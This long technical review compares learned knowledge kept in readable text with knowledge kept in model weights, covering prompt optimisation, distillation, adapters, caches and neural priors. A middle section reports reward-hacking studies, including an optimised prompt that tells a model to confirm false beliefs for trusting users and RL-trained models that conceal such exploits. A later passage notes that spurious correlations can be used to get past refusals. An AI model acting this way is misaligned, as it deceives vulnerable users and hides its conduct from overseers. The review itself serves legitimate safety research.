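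The ranking on HoVer-hard reverses GEPA's ranking on HoVer, even though the base model was the same. The harder claims may explain some of this, but so may the length of training. Each weight update on CodeIO and HoVer-hard used 256 trials. At that rate, the 24,000 trials that GRPO had in the earlier comparison would have allowed about 94 updates, whereas Tiwari's CodeIO runs lasted at least 1,100 updates, or about 280,000 trials. Text improves quickly and then levels off, so which method does better depends partly on when the experimenter stops.

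The fitted ceilings are only rough estimates. In another of the team's comparisons on HoVer-hard, the best version of the weights-only model reached 19.7%, above its estimated ceiling of 17.3%.

The advantage of combining text and weights depends on revising the text throughout training. When Tiwari and colleagues optimised the instructions once, froze them and then trained the weights, accuracy on CodeIO was 41.5%, against 41.4% without optimised instructions. On HoVer-hard it was 19.3%, against 19.7%. Training the weights eventually provided whatever the instructions had contributed. Alternating between optimising the instructions and training the weights raised accuracy to 43.7% on CodeIO and 22.9% on HoVer-hard.

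Alternating also left part of the learned behaviour in the text. After 650 updates on CodeIO, the combined system scored 43.1%. Without its instructions it scored 25.1%, below the 38.1% scored by training the weights alone. This result is mildly encouraging for imitative generalisation, because a system can apparently learn to rely on text that people can read. But the text was of little use without the matching weights. On HoVer-hard, the original model scored 10.6% with the evolved instructions, half of what the trained model scored with them.

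Text is most useful when there is almost no reward to train the weights on. Tiwari and colleagues made up a puzzle that requires finding a path through a graph. The starting model almost never solved it, and training the weights alone made hardly any progress for about 250 updates because nearly every trial got a reward of zero. The combined system also used written feedback on where each attempted path had gone wrong, and it began to earn rewards after about 50 updates.

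*Beyond Weight Updates* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern with AI agents, which complete tasks by using software tools. The text being searched included instructions, tool descriptions and written procedures. On a benchmark of software bugs, the success rate rose from 31% to 48% with new text, 52% with new weights and 61% with both. On command-line tasks, the gain from text was 55% as large as the gain from weights, while on office tasks it was slightly larger. Training the weights took about 800 GPU hours. Chen counts the text search as zero GPU hours, but that leaves out the three runs per task needed to score each candidate text. The study is by a single independent researcher, so it needs replication.

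### Exploits in plain English

People can inspect a written strategy before anyone uses it, and this is the main reason to put up with a lower score. Biddulph and Carroll tested how much such an inspection reveals when the reward has a flaw. Models trained on a flawed reward often learn reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the flaw instead of doing the intended task. The researchers set up three tasks with flaws of this kind:

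- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The reward favoured following the hint if there was one, and answering correctly if there wasn't.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users described false or speculative beliefs. The reward favoured agreeing with users whose history showed that they trusted AI advice uncritically, and correcting the sceptical ones.
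- In Word Chain, the model built chains of linked words, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", and then criticised its own work. Another language model read the criticism while grading the chain, so admitting a flaw could cost points.

Researchers ran GEPA on each task and also trained weights by reinforcement learning. When GEPA's instructions led to frequent hacking, they described the exploit in a significant majority of cases. Models that learned to hack about as often through weight training mentioned the exploit less consistently in their written reasoning. The difference appeared in all three settings.

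The optimised instructions could be very explicit. One set for Targeted Sycophancy told the model to check the user's history first. If the user had consulted professionals or double-checked advice, the model should debunk the belief. If the user had followed advice without review, it should confirm the belief and cite hidden knowledge or advanced technology. The models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned that they were treating the two groups differently.

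These settings somewhat favoured text. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, so a trained model had little need to mention them. By contrast, hacking in programming tasks usually takes planning, which tends to appear in the reasoning anyway.

The researchers then had a language model delete the lines that described the exploit. The score on the flawed reward generally fell, the score on the intended task rose, and the model hacked less often. An optimised prompt mixes legitimate advice with exploits, and deleting the exploits kept most of the benefit of the advice.

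Some hacking survived the deletions. In a few cases, the language model removed the main description of the behaviour but left lines that indirectly encouraged it. One such line in Hinted MMLU described the model as a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script, which made the model copy the script's answer more often when the hint was a fake grading script. In Targeted Sycophancy, advice to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model confirm users' delusions. Examples of the bad behaviour could also encourage it. Hacking was still less common than before the deletions, and Biddulph thinks a careful human reader could probably spot such lines.

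A harder problem is that optimised instructions show an auditor only how the model's behaviour changed, not what it was before. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimisation. GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to skip it, so the instructions might never have mentioned the skipping. The researchers had to reword the task until the model was honest before optimisation began.

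In two of the three settings, even the best optimised instructions earned less reward than reinforcement learning. The gap narrowed when GEPA was given example answers from a model already trained on the task by reinforcement learning, even without that model's reasoning. Biddulph thinks some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words, but that better search methods would close much of the gap.

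GEPA keeps whatever raises the score, much like a search for z that uses only the likelihood, whereas Barnes's imitative generalisation also uses the prior. Deleting the bad lines afterwards applies a kind of prior, but only at the last step. Under imitative generalisation, an instruction to deceive trusting users would count against a candidate from the start, so the search would favour honest strategies that score almost as well. Nobody has yet tested whether it would find them.

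### Readable text with unexpected effects

A person who reads every word of some instructions can still misjudge how they will affect a model. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running GEPA in reverse, rewarding it for instructions that lowered a model's score on competition mathematics. The instructions had to describe the task properly and could not contradict it. The resulting instructions added harmless trivia, including the fact that honey never spoils, to an ordinary request for an answer in a fixed format. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, and the model usually ended by copying the placeholder from the format description instead of filling in its answer.

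Nothing in those instructions looks dangerous, so a labeller judging their plausibility would probably find them odd but acceptable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working system in which a prompt change raised an AI judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system was no better at identifying defects. Wahi concludes that limiting how much a prompt may change doesn't limit how much the behaviour changes, because one line can have a large effect and a long addition almost none.

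This matters a great deal once networks that imitate people do most of the reading, and less in the original form of imitative generalisation, where people read z and reason from it. The imitating networks could react to a feature of the text that a person would ignore, and the search would then favour texts with that feature. Barnes proposes collecting fresh human judgements during the search to catch this.

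### The networks behind the text

In all these experiments, networks trained by gradient descent both propose the text and read it. Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write instructions for a model with 8 billion weights, so the text search could also draw on what a much larger model had learned. The count of trials excludes the trillions of tokens used to train both models.

Gradient training can also improve the search itself. In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion weights to edit instructions. They rewarded each edit by how much it improved accuracy. If they had rewarded final accuracy instead, an edit that lowered accuracy from 80% to 70% would have earned more than one that raised it from 30% to 60%.

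They tested the editor on instructions for writing database queries. The same small model followed the instructions in every case, and only the method of editing them varied:

| Editor | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original instructions) | 57.2 |
| The small model, untrained | 62.2 |
| GEPA | 62.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 | 65.2 |
| The small model, trained to edit | 67.3 |

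The small editor performed much worse than the two larger models before training and outperformed them afterwards, though newer models have since replaced those two. The trained editor could also improve instructions for other models without further training. A trained editor could probably help a search for z in the same way.

However, the editor's reward depended only on accuracy. Biddulph does not expect language models to write illegible instructions unless someone trains them to, and the instructions GEPA has produced so far have all been at least partly readable. There is less reason to expect readable instructions from an editor trained only for results, because an obscure phrase gets the same reward as a clear one that works equally well. Imitative generalisation would have to include human judgements of z in the editor's reward.

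### Against supervised training

Reinforcement learning is easier to compete with than the unrestricted neural baseline that imitative generalisation is compared against. The dataset D contains correct answers, so that baseline can learn by supervised training, without first having to produce a good answer by chance.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, compared optimised text with supervised training on the same labels. They collected classification tasks from 24 published papers, such as sorting hateful posts into types, and tried to replace the papers' models with Jev, a commercial model that takes a written question and returns a probability for each option. They never trained Jev, but they could improve the questions.

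For 13 configurations of these tasks, each method had 500 labelled examples and a separate set for validation. The measure was the share of the gap it closed between a plain question to Jev and the published method. If the plain question scores 60 and the published method 80, for example, a score of 74 closes 70% of the gap. The medians were as follows:

- Optimised questions closed 72%.
- Small language models with all their weights fine-tuned closed 59%.
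- An adapter trained on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, closed 97%.

Standard GEPA closed only about half as much as the researchers' own text search. Their search did better mainly because it could include a logistic regression, a small statistical model that learns how much weight to give the answer to each question. The 72% therefore also depends on trained weights, but only a few, and each belongs to a question that a person can read. A typical search cost $1.66. The comparison with the adapter isn't perfectly controlled, since Jev and Qwen are different models, but a difference of 25 percentage points is large.

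Five hundred labels is also a small enough amount of data for a short text to hold. If each label is a choice among four options, all 500 contain at most 1,000 bits. At about one bit per character, a 1,000-word text has room for six times that. A million such labels could contain up to 2 million bits, and a short text would have to leave most of that out. Much of it may be noise, but even the useful part may not fit in the text, while the weights have room for it.

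The results for plain questions, with no labels or optimisation, support the same conclusion. Jev typically reached 87% of the published score when there were at most ten possible answers, but only 61% when there were a hundred or more. One task was to match reports of cyberattacks to 737 known techniques. Jev's first choice was right 44% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that had learned the techniques from labelled examples. Overall, plain questions matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, including only 4 of the 38 where that method had trained on the task's own labels.

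Jev's errors most often occurred because the annotators had followed a rule that wasn't clear from the label's name. In one dataset, "incitement to violence" also covered posts that promoted hate groups. Jev interpreted the label literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. A readable z seems able to hold this kind of knowledge, since one sentence is enough to state the rule.

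Such rules explain little of the improvement, though. Šuppa and Kopčan picked out 65 sentences in the optimised questions that stated a convention of this kind. Adding them to the plain questions raised the score by 2.5 points, whereas the full optimised questions raised it by 14.4. Deleting them from the optimised questions did not clearly do more harm than deleting the same amount of other text. Most of the gain came from the rest of the wording, the extra questions and the way the regression combined the answers, so a person could read all of it and still find it hard to say what the system had learned.

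### A moving target

Even a method that caught up with today's weights would have to keep improving, because the weights are improving quickly too. The earlier comparison between GPT-3.5 and a recent model came from OpenAI's November 2026 record of pretraining loss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed that record the same month in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data, would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI considers it conceivable that AI will bring many more advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

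Prompt optimisation benefits from this progress, because better models are better at writing and following instructions. Imitative generalisation benefits less directly. A stronger language model can propose better candidates for z, but nobody has read or judged the knowledge that stays in its weights. For people to reach the same predictions from z, it has to contain whatever the new models have learned that people don't know. The faster the loss falls, the more of this knowledge there is to write down each month.

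Hubinger's standard of training-competitiveness also becomes harder to meet, because improvement is now so fast that a given lead over rivals allows a much shorter delay than it would have in 2025. None of the text experiments measured how far an optimised text can lower the loss on a broad sample of unseen writing or code, so nobody knows how large the gap is on OpenAI's scale.

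## When does compiling knowledge into weights beat reapplying it to every example?

Compiling a text into weights saves a system from rereading it for every question. But compiling also takes computation, so it reduces the total only if the system answers enough questions about the text. It also usually loses some accuracy and makes the knowledge harder to correct and trace.

### Amortised inference

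*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) uses "amortised inference" to mean computing in advance so that a system can answer a wide range of later questions quickly. A memoryless method works out every answer from scratch, even when the same question comes up twice.

In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) tested whether people reuse earlier answers. Participants saw a hierarchy of officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general defects with probability 0.5. Any other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior has defected, and 0.3 otherwise.

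Suppose a captain reports to the general, and both of the captain's lieutenants have defected. Before this news, the captain was equally likely to have defected or not. Both lieutenants would defect with probability 0.7² = 0.49 if the captain had defected and 0.3² = 0.09 if not, so the chance that the captain has defected is 0.49 / 0.58, or 0.845. The general has a 0.7 chance of having defected if the captain has and a 0.3 chance if not, which gives an overall chance of 0.7 × 0.845 + 0.3 × 0.155 = 0.64. Anyone who remembers the 0.845 only has to do this last sum.

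Mistakes carry over in the same way. Someone who had guessed 0.7 for the captain would get 0.58 for the general. Gershman and Goodman looked for this pattern in 146 people. When the simpler question came first, their answers to the harder one correlated weakly (0.28) with what their earlier answers implied. When the simpler question came second, there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, people answered faster when they could reuse an earlier answer.

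A system does the computation to learn a shortcut once, but any error in the shortcut can affect every later answer. The shortcuts in Stuhlmüller and colleagues' method are estimates that become exact only with unlimited training samples, so the method uses them to propose answers, and a sampler checks each proposal against the full model before accepting it. A network that answers from its weights normally has no such check.

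### Consulting z a million times

To score one candidate z, imitative generalisation has to apply it to every example in D. Suppose z is 10,000 tokens long, D holds a million questions of 100 tokens each, and the network imitating the labellers has 8 billion weights. At two FLOPs per weight for each token, reading z once takes 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, and rereading it for every question takes 1.6 × 10²⁰. One training pass over the same questions would take the unrestricted neural baseline about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a thirty-third as much. The search also has to score many candidates. It could score the weaker ones on a sample of D, but the strongest would need more of D.

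The last step of the procedure, in which a final network learns to imitate people's answers, is amortised inference. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes adds that the networks in the procedure should share weights in practice. The final network should then take less compute to train, since it would already have learned much of what it needs.

### The break-even point

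Compiling a text into weights pays for itself after

Q = C / (r − w)

questions, where C is the one-off cost of compiling, r is the cost of consulting the text for one question, and w is the extra cost per question of using the compiled version. For the 8-billion-weight model and the 10,000-token text, r is 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and w is close to zero. If compiling means training on 10 million tokens of questions and answers about the text, C is 4.8 × 10¹⁷, and Q is 3,000.

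The break-even number of questions, Q, doesn't depend on the size of the model. Training takes three times as much computation per token as reading, so Q is three times the number of training tokens divided by the length of the text in tokens. A method that needs half as many training tokens breaks even after half as many questions.

If the model also has to write the training text, generating 10 million tokens takes another 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and raises the break-even point to 4,000 questions. This assumes that the model processes the source text only once. If it reread the source for each of 20,000 examples of 500 tokens, the rereading would take far more compute than the training, and the break-even point would be about 24,000 questions.

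Few texts attract that many questions. *KVShareArena* (2026) cites a workload in which the top 3% of documents served 60% of requests. If 1,000 documents with this pattern received a million questions, the 30 most popular would get 20,000 each and the others about 400 each. At a threshold of 3,000 questions, compiling would be worthwhile only for those 30.

Knowledge can also be compiled into an index. *RAG Deserves an Index* (2026) extrapolates from 20 documents to estimate that indexing 500 would take about 26 million tokens, and that the index would save that many tokens after about 580 questions to the whole collection. An index is less compact than weights, but people can read it.

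### Keeping the processed text

A model can process a text once and reuse the work for later questions. When a transformer reads, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses to process later tokens. A server can save these in a key–value cache and load them for the next question.

Caching greatly reduces the advantage of compiling. In an 8-billion-weight model with 36 layers, each using 4,096 numbers per token for its comparisons, consulting 10,000 cached tokens adds about 5.9 × 10⁹ FLOPs for each new token. A question and answer of 300 tokens then takes an extra 1.8 × 10¹² FLOPs, about a ninetieth of the compute needed to reread the 10,000 tokens. The number of questions at which compiling breaks even therefore rises from 3,000 to about 270,000.

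Caching helps the search for z even more, because one cache can be reused across all of D. Scoring a candidate on the million questions now takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, less than half of the baseline's training pass. The search's total compute then depends mainly on how many candidates it has to try.

However, caches need a lot of memory. The figures for Qwen3-8B in *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) work out to about 0.15 megabytes per token. A 10,000-token text, roughly 50 kilobytes as characters, therefore needs a cache of about 1.5 gigabytes. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) includes storage and transfer in its cost model and notes that transfer costs limit how cheap loading can become.

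Commercial prices reflect some of this. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports that in early January 2026 Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $3.75 to write them to a cache and $0.30 to read them back. If consulting the text costs a tenth as much and compiling still costs the same, the break-even point rises to 30,000 questions, so compiling isn't worthwhile even for the 30 popular documents.

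At those prices, a cache pays for itself on the second question if that question comes soon enough. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's cache lasted five minutes, after which the next question was charged at the higher price for writing to the cache again. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google charged 4.5 cents an hour to store 10,000 tokens, and each question saved about 1.1 cents, so the cache needed about four questions an hour to break even. Text that people consult only occasionally is cheaper to reread than to cache.

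Fetching only the relevant passages from a large collection can be cheaper than caching all of it. *Inject or Navigate?* found that, for one document of about 35,000 tokens, caching the whole document became cheaper than fetching passages after about seven questions. For six documents totalling 163,000 tokens, fetching passages was cheaper regardless of the number of questions.

### Context distillation

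The usual way to compile a document is context distillation. One model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the document c along with each question x, while the student sees only the question. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model writes questions about the document.
2. The teacher answers them with the document in its context, and the system records the probabilities it gives to possible tokens.
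3. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise the average of KL(p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x)), where p and p′ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for an answer y.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's answers using the student's probabilities. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two possible answers and the student assigns 50% to each, the divergence is 0.53 bits. It is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

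The student must not see the context during training. In *P^2O* (2026), a model learned to reason from answers produced with the help of extra instructions. When the instructions stayed visible during training, the model came to depend on them and scored 55.6% without them, less than the 60.5% from ordinary reinforcement learning. When the instructions were hidden during training, it scored 65.2%.

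A student can even outperform a model that has the context in its prompt. In *UniSD* (2026), a distilled student averaged 73.3 on six benchmarks, against 69.0 for the best way of prompting the original model, and needed 500 to 1,500 fewer tokens of examples per question. But the improvement may not come from knowledge in the context. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports that distilling from a teacher given correct solutions raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 10.6 points, while distilling from one given a generic instruction to be brief raised it by 17.5. The paper suggests that much of the gain came from making the model's output less uncertain.

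### Doc-to-LoRA

Distilling one document into a model's weights can take several minutes. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI introduced in February 2026, trains a hypernetwork, a second network with 309 million weights, to predict the weight change that distillation would produce. The target model processes the document once, and the hypernetwork turns the activations from each layer into an adapter. The adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + αBA, where A and B are thin matrices and α sets the strength of the change. For a long document, the system makes one adapter per 8,000 tokens and joins them.

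Charakorn and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from long documents, they compared each method's score with that of the same model reading the document in its context:

| Method | Share of in-context score | Time per document | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 86% | 0.2 s | 11.5 GB |
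| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 84% | 0.6 s | 3.8 GB |
| Distillation with 5 generated questions | 70% | 73 s | 79.4 GB |
| Distillation with 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 s | 59.9 GB |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90% | 40 s | 7.8 GB |

The last row is a reference point, since a real system doesn't have the question in advance. Doc-to-LoRA came close to that result in a fraction of a second. But on two other sets of long documents, it reached only about 48% and 54% of the in-context score. Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation to overtake Doc-to-LoRA given hundreds or thousands of questions per document.

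The lost accuracy more likely comes from writing the information into the weights or getting it out again than from a lack of space in the adapter. For this model, an adapter for one 8,000-token section has about 2.4 million weights. At the 2 bits per weight measured for adapters in the capacity experiments described earlier, it could hold 4.8 million bits, while 8,000 tokens of English contain roughly 40,000 bits.

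Most of the computation for compiling has moved into training the hypernetwork. Training took 100,000 steps with more than 200,000 tokens of documents in each, or over 20 billion tokens, as much text as two million documents of 10,000 tokens. Once the hypernetwork is trained, compiling a new document takes little more computation than reading it, so compiling saves computation after only a few questions. The choice between compiling a document and rereading it then depends more on accuracy than on computation.

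The adapter can also interfere with unrelated questions. When the researchers compiled only the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked reading-comprehension questions, the model scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when that sentence was in its context instead. They suspect the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the compiled text, because every question in its training was.

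Diao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-Atom*, retested the released version of Doc-to-LoRA. Across 13 test sets it averaged 37.9 with Gemma, against 48.8 for reading the document in context. It rarely refused questions that the document didn't answer, scoring between 1 and 15 out of 100 on this. Their own system splits a document into separate facts, makes a tiny adapter for each, and combines only the adapters that seem relevant to the question. It scored between 58 and 98 on refusal, but its average accuracy was almost the same as Doc-to-LoRA's, at 38.0.

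### Context, caches and weights compared

In September 2026, Rakotonirina and colleagues compared several places to keep a document, using Qwen3-8B and five sets of questions on subjects such as patient records and company accounts. Besides text in the context and changes to the weights, they tested two kinds of compressed cache. Compaction computes a smaller cache that imitates the model's attention to the full one, and Cartridges trains a small cache by distillation. These are the average scores when the system knew which document to use:

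| Where the document is kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 24.9 |
| Text in the context | 73.6 |
| Cache at half size, Compaction | 73.4 |
| Cache at half size, Cartridges | 70.6 |
| Weights, LoRA adapter | 64.5 |
| Weights, another type of adapter | 62.2 |
| Weights, all of them fine-tuned | 59.8 |

Weights were the least accurate, even though they took the least compute per question. They did much worse when the system had to combine several retrieved documents. Averaging three LoRA adapters instead of using one cut accuracy on the company accounts from 34.5% to 4.9%, and training one adapter on all the documents together raised it only to 13.0%. Cartridges can be concatenated like passages of text, and their accuracy on the patient records rose from 70.8% with one retrieved passage to 83.2% with ten.

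Some methods also damaged the model's other abilities. Cartridges lowered scores on general tests by 6% on average, mostly in programming. Fine-tuning all the weights did serious harm, while LoRA adapters and Compaction did almost none. The test sets averaged between 2 and 20 questions per document, far fewer than the thousands needed to make up for the training.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, explain when weights can still win on accuracy. They measure the value of new data by the number of bits it saves in encoding answers that the model hasn't seen. On average,

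saving = bits stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss.

Prior repair is the improvement in the model's general predictions, such as those about the format of an answer. Decoding loss is the loss from the model's imperfect use of the information it has stored. A text that fits in the context window is stored without loss, so weights can't hold more of its information about the answer and can only do better if the model uses that information more effectively.

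Trained weights sometimes beat a model that reads the examples in context. In one of their tests, Chlon and Huang compared the two at predicting air pressure on aerofoils. With 128 example designs, the trained network won every run. With 32, the model that read them in context won two runs out of three. This fits the pattern in prompt optimisation, where training weights did relatively better as the data increased. In imitative generalisation, the dataset D may contain billions of examples, far more than in this test.

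### Questions that training did not anticipate

A model can often draw conclusions from a text in its context that it can't draw after training on the same text. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with descriptions of invented celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the training text always gave the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost always right with the whole training set in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. It did worse than guessing because it preferred names that had been the correct continuation for other celebrities in training.

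The difference was smaller elsewhere. When the invented facts formed a connected body of knowledge, fine-tuning alone handled some reversals, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusion. Neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the training data.

Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training texts in context and write out reversals and other inferences, which they added to the training data. This largely closed the gap between fine-tuning and reading in context, and fine-tuning often did as well or better. Context distillation is similar, since the teacher model answers with the document in its context. Both methods increase the compute needed for compiling, and both help only with the kinds of question that someone thought to include.

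In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trace these failures to a common cause. Training stores what the current task needs and tends to leave out information useful only for a different task. They contrast this with experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze. The rats ignored the food and water, but later, when hungry or thirsty, they went straight to them. Networks seldom learn this way. Putting the original experience back into the context helped on many of the tests, but the tests used a retrieval system that always found the right experience, which a real one would not.

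In imitative generalisation, this is less of a problem as long as the questions come from D*, because the final network trains on a sample of the same questions. If people later want to ask something else, they would have to return to z and either consult it directly or train another network.

### Corrections

Correcting a text can be as simple as changing a sentence and rebuilding the cache. If each document has its own adapter, replacing the adapter is also easy, since Doc-to-LoRA can compile the corrected document in under a second. Correction is harder when changes accumulate and the system compiles the old and new information together.

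*Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 3,000 texts, each followed by a correction to some of its facts. With Qwen3, Doc-to-LoRA's answers contained an average of 44% of the words in the reference answers. The correct information was usually still there, but the model often ranked outdated words above the current ones. Counting a word as found if it was among the model's five most likely choices raised the figure in the paper's analysis from 46% to 72%.

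The proposed remedy, PLUME, strengthens the part of the weight change that the correction produced. It also searches the original text for the latest relevant passage and compiles that passage separately for each question. This raised the average to 58%, but it requires keeping the text and searching it for every question, which gives up part of the saving.

### Tracing an answer to a sentence

When the text is in the context, anyone can test how much an answer depends on a sentence by deleting that sentence and rerunning the model. Chlon and Huang measure this dependence by the change in the answer's probability. When two language models checked claims against evidence, this measure separated supported claims from unsupported ones with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test has to rebuild the cache from the deletion onwards, because the later entries already contain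 information from the deleted sentence.

The same test works on compiled knowledge, but the document has to be compiled again after each deletion. Deleting each sentence in turn from a 400-sentence document would take about 80 seconds with Doc-to-LoRA, at the speed in the table above, and more than two days with distillation using 25 questions. Neither method would show how the model got from the sentence to the answer.

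Doc-to-Atom makes knowledge easier to trace by linking each of its small adapters to the passage it came from. A person can see which facts the system selected for a question. The selection doesn't prove that the answer follows from those facts, but it shows the person where to start checking. Rakotonirina and colleagues warn that knowledge in weights or caches is "harder to inspect or update" than a retrieved passage.

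The final network in imitative generalisation has no such links. People can check one of its answers by working through z themselves, much as the sampler in amortised inference checks a proposal against the full model. If the two answers differ, either the network or the people made a mistake. But each check takes as much work as the network was supposed to save, so people can check only a small share of the answers.

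## What prior do weights carry, and what is lost when nobody can read it?

When many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, the implicit prior determines which one training produces. Researchers have measured several of its general tendencies, such as a strong bias towards simple functions. But people can't tell from these tendencies which hypothesis a particular network has learned, and with an ordinary network they can't judge that hypothesis before they use it.

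### Five ways to fit one example

Consider a model with two inputs and two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and correct answer 5, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it. For a new case with inputs 0 and 1, the model's answer is w₂.

| Training method | w₁ | w₂ (the answer to the new case) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, starting from 0 and 0 | 2 | 1 |
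| Gradient descent, starting from 0 and 3 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| The same, with a small penalty on squared weights | 2 | 1 |
| Equal steps for both weights, starting from 0 and 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent on the weights' square roots, starting from 0.01 | 2.49 | 0.02 |

The slope for w₁ is always twice the slope for w₂, because its input is twice as large. Gradient descent therefore moves in the same direction from any starting point and stops at the nearest weights that fit. The penalty is a form of regularisation that gradually removes the effect of the starting point. An optimiser that uses only the sign of each slope changes both weights equally, as Adam roughly does in its first steps. The model in the last row has a different architecture. It stores the square root of each weight, and gradient descent changes each root in proportion to its current size, so the root with the larger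 input soon grows far larger than the other. This model can still represent any pair of positive weights, so the new architecture changes the prior while leaving the hypothesis class almost the same.

Mathematicians have proved similar results for larger models. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews several of them. For example, when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on the usual losses tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. For most practical networks, nobody can calculate the outcome in advance, so researchers have to measure it.

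### Counting functions

One way to measure a prior is to set the weights at random many times and count how often each function appears. For example, a single neuron can read two bits and output 1 if their weighted sum plus an offset is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If the two weights and the offset are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the neuron gives the same output for every input in 55% of draws, although only 2 of the 16 possible functions of two bits do this. It copies the first bit in 4.8% of draws and computes AND in 1.5%. XOR never appears because a single neuron of this kind cannot compute it.

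In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) estimated this prior for a network with seven input bits and ten layers of 40 neurons. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights 100 million times and estimated each function's complexity, K, from how well its list of 128 outputs compressed. With suitable random weights, a function's probability was roughly proportional to 2^−K, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability. A function is probable under this prior if many settings of the weights produce it, and degenerate directions are one reason that some functions have so many such settings.

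Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had found the same kind of bias in ReLU networks in 2018, but they could not establish that it made networks generalise well, because they had no way to weaken it. Mingard and colleagues used the tanh activation function instead, which let them weaken the bias by making the random weights larger. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and choosing among them at random is no better than guessing on the test inputs. Networks with the strong bias made far fewer errors than networks with the weak one when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

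The weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a prior proportional to 2^−K only just cancels this growth. Each level of complexity then gets about the same total probability. If the prior were proportional to 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as probable as functions of complexity 20.

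The training data then rule out most wrong functions. A function that gives the wrong answer on 10% of inputs has about one chance in 850 of fitting 64 random examples (0.9⁶⁴). Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior by this chance of fitting and could predict fairly well how complex the functions found by gradient descent would be. On this task, most of the simplicity bias is therefore present before training begins. They limit this conclusion to why large networks generalise at all, and think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the optimiser introduces.

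### Coarse patterns and shortcuts

Networks also tend to learn simpler patterns first. The simplest statistics of a text are the frequencies of single tokens, then of neighbouring pairs, then of longer sequences. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) found that transformers first learn interactions among a few tokens and later add interactions among more. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as part of a general pattern in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on small random batches. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), larger models move on to predictions based on longer sequences, while smaller ones stay closer to the short-sequence statistics.

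A coarse pattern, like the snow behind the huskies, causes trouble if it predicts the answer only in the training data. Language models use such shortcuts too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that they rely on correlations between a prompt's grammatical form and its subject area, and that people can exploit this reliance to get past a model's refusals. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 124 misleading patterns on 15 models that answer questions about images, and even the leading models of the time often relied on the patterns. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models with unseen patterns but lowered their overall performance.

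### A different optimiser, a different solution

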